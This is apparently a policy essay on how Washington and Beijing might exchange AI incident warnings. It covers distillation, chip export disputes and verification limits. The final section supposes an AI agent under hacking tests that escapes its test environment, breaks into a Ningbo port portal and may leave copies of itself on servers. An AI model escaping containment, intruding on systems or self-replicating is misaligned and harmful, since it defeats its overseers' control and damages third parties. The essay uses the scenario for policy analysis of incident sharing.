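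Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Staff could exchange a test message each week and an account of an old, public incident each month. They would learn whom to call and what the other side means by words such as "serious".

The two countries' armed forces are trying to repair their own lines of communication. In September the two governments agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and a new working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. AI officials could learn from its work what the Chinese armed forces are willing to put in writing.

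### The case for a narrow exchange

The strongest reason to exchange information is that both governments lose if criminals or terrorists get hold of dangerous AI models. Neither gains a military advantage over the other when a gang attacks hospitals in both countries, so each has little reason to worry about relative gains (which side benefits more from the exchange). Brookings calls the May discussions a significant result of the summit and says they got too little attention.

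Each side may also hold only part of the evidence. If a gang used a Chinese open-weight model against American hospitals, American investigators would have the record of the attack, while the Chinese developer would know how it had tried to stop such misuse. The developer couldn't recall the model, but it could fix the weakness in its next one. Sharing works only if both governments want to stop the gang. The United States has often accused Chinese hackers of working for the state, and Beijing is unlikely to help expose hackers it employs.

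The 2025 study of where geopolitical rivals could cooperate on technical AI safety offers three criteria for choosing subjects: whether joint work could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. By these criteria, verification mechanisms and shared protocols are comparatively suitable subjects for research. Verification mechanisms are ways to check that a developer is keeping a promise, and protocols are agreed procedures, for example for handling a dangerous model.

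By these criteria, some of the "best practices" for testing that Bessent hopes to exchange are safer to share than others. A rule that developers must test a model before releasing it, or must keep an agent under test away from the internet, is a protocol and reveals almost nothing. Sharing the elicitation techniques that make a test of hacking ability reliable could help a rival improve its models. The two governments could agree on when to test and what to record without showing each other the tests. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri proposes that the next talks cover what developers must do before they release a system, which is mostly the safer kind of information to share.

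Experts disagree about whether the balance of power currently favours cooperation. Chan told The Straits Times that Trump feels free to approve talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel there that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Both can be right, because Trump may feel secure while Chinese officials expect to overtake the United States. Cooperation would then depend on American confidence in staying ahead, which a single impressive Chinese model could destroy.

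McGuire still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence, though he suspects the September results are near the limit of what the relationship allows. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic short-term goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Such a conversation would be modest in scope, and neither government would lose much if it failed.

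### Copied models, chips and verification

American officials who want less cooperation can point to allegations of theft. In the spring, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a White House memo alleging that Chinese organisations were running "industrial-scale" efforts to take advanced AI from US developers, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). China denies such accusations. One way to copy a model, called distillation, is to send it a very large number of questions and train another model on the answers.

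The accusation matters for incident reports because the log of an agent that has broken into a well-defended network shows how to carry out a difficult task, which makes it good training material. An American official could reasonably refuse to give a rival the kind of material that American companies are trying to stop it from taking. This objection does not apply to a notice that gives only the time of an intrusion and the address it came from, since that information would not improve anyone's model.

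Copying also gives the two countries more reason to warn each other. If a Chinese developer trained a model on an American model's answers, the new model might also pick up some of the American model's flaws. A flaw that first appeared in a model from California could then appear a few months later in one from Hangzhou that anyone could download and use against American companies.

China's main complaint is about chips. On 12 November, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. Four days later the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia,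 Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

Bessent defends both policies. He told CNBC that American companies must keep their technological lead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using for hacking. Such remarks make it harder for Chinese officials to trust American safety warnings. So far the dispute has not stopped the two governments from talking, since the farm negotiators met a week after the new rule. But it may have affected the AI talks, which directly concern the disputed technology.

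Opponents also object that neither side could verify the other's promises. This objection is strong against promises to keep humans in charge of military AI, but weak against promises to share incident notices. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding on military AI. An outsider who sees a missile launch can't tell whether a person made the decision or merely pressed a button when a computer recommended it. An incident notice requires less trust, because the recipient can check much of it against its own records and loses little by acting on a false one. For example, a mistaken American warning might lead Beijing to take a portal offline for an afternoon.

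The difficulty of verification is therefore a good argument against a broad treaty, which Chan considers very unlikely for the foreseeable future anyway, but a poor one against sending warnings. Either government could still withhold reports, so each would have to assume that there were accidents it never heard about.

### An escaped agent

Suppose an American company is testing the hacking ability of an unreleased AI agent. The agent gets out of its test environment and, before the company stops it, breaks into a cargo-booking portal in the Chinese port of Ningbo. The company tells the US government the same day. Washington could send Beijing this message:

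> At 14:00 UTC on 3 March, an AI agent that an American company was testing left its test environment. It entered a cargo-booking portal in Ningbo through a flaw in the login page, using the four internet addresses listed below. The company stopped it at 19:30. No American government body directed the agent. Please search your logs for these addresses and tell us if you find any activity after 19:30.

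The port operator could use this message to find the intrusion, repair the login page and check that the agent has gone. The message reveals that an American company has an agent capable of breaking in, but the operator could probably infer that from the portal's records. It contains nothing about how the company built the model.

Washington would have more information than this, and would have to decide what to do with each item.

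| Information | How it helps China | What it could give away | Send it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times, addresses and affected systems | Find the intrusion and confirm that it is over | Almost nothing | Yes |
| The kind of flaw the agent used | Repair the portal | A way into similar portals elsewhere | Yes, without the attack code |
| The agent's task, in one sentence | Judge whether this was an attack | A little about how the company tests | Yes |
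| How the agent left the test environment | Check Chinese test environments for the same weakness | Gaps in the company's security | Only if other developers use the same software |
| How long the agent can work without help | Estimate the possible damage | How advanced the model is | Not once the agent has stopped |
| The full log of its actions and reasoning | Check the whole account | Training material for a competing model | No |
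| The training method and the model's weights | Hardly at all | How to build or copy the model | No |

China could check the times and addresses within hours. It could not check the claim that no American government body was involved, so it would have to judge that claim by how the agent behaved. If the agent collected cargo prices and left, the intrusion would look more like an accident than if it had mapped the port's cranes and hidden a way back in.

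The decision becomes harder if the company has lost control of the agent. China would need to know whether the agent can copy itself to other machines and how long it can keep operating, because defenders search for many copies differently than for one. That information would also show Beijing how far ahead the American company is. Washington could reveal less by telling China only what to expect from the agent, for instance that it may have left copies of itself on any server it entered. If Washington withheld even this to protect a commercial lead, the copies might spread from Ningbo back to American ports.

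If the same accident happened to a Chinese developer, Beijing would have different worries about sharing the details. If the escaped agent ran on a Chinese open-weight model, Beijing could name the model and describe its abilities without revealing much, since American testers could already examine it themselves. But the internet addresses, the least sensitive item for Washington, could be the most sensitive for Beijing, because they might show that the developer was renting restricted American chips in a Malaysian data centre.

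China could send only the addresses that the American victim would find in its own logs. This would still be useful, because the victim may not have checked them. But the last address in the chain might belong to the data centre. The United States could ease the problem by promising never to use incident notices to enforce its export controls, but an official who had just learned of a violation would find it hard to keep that promise.
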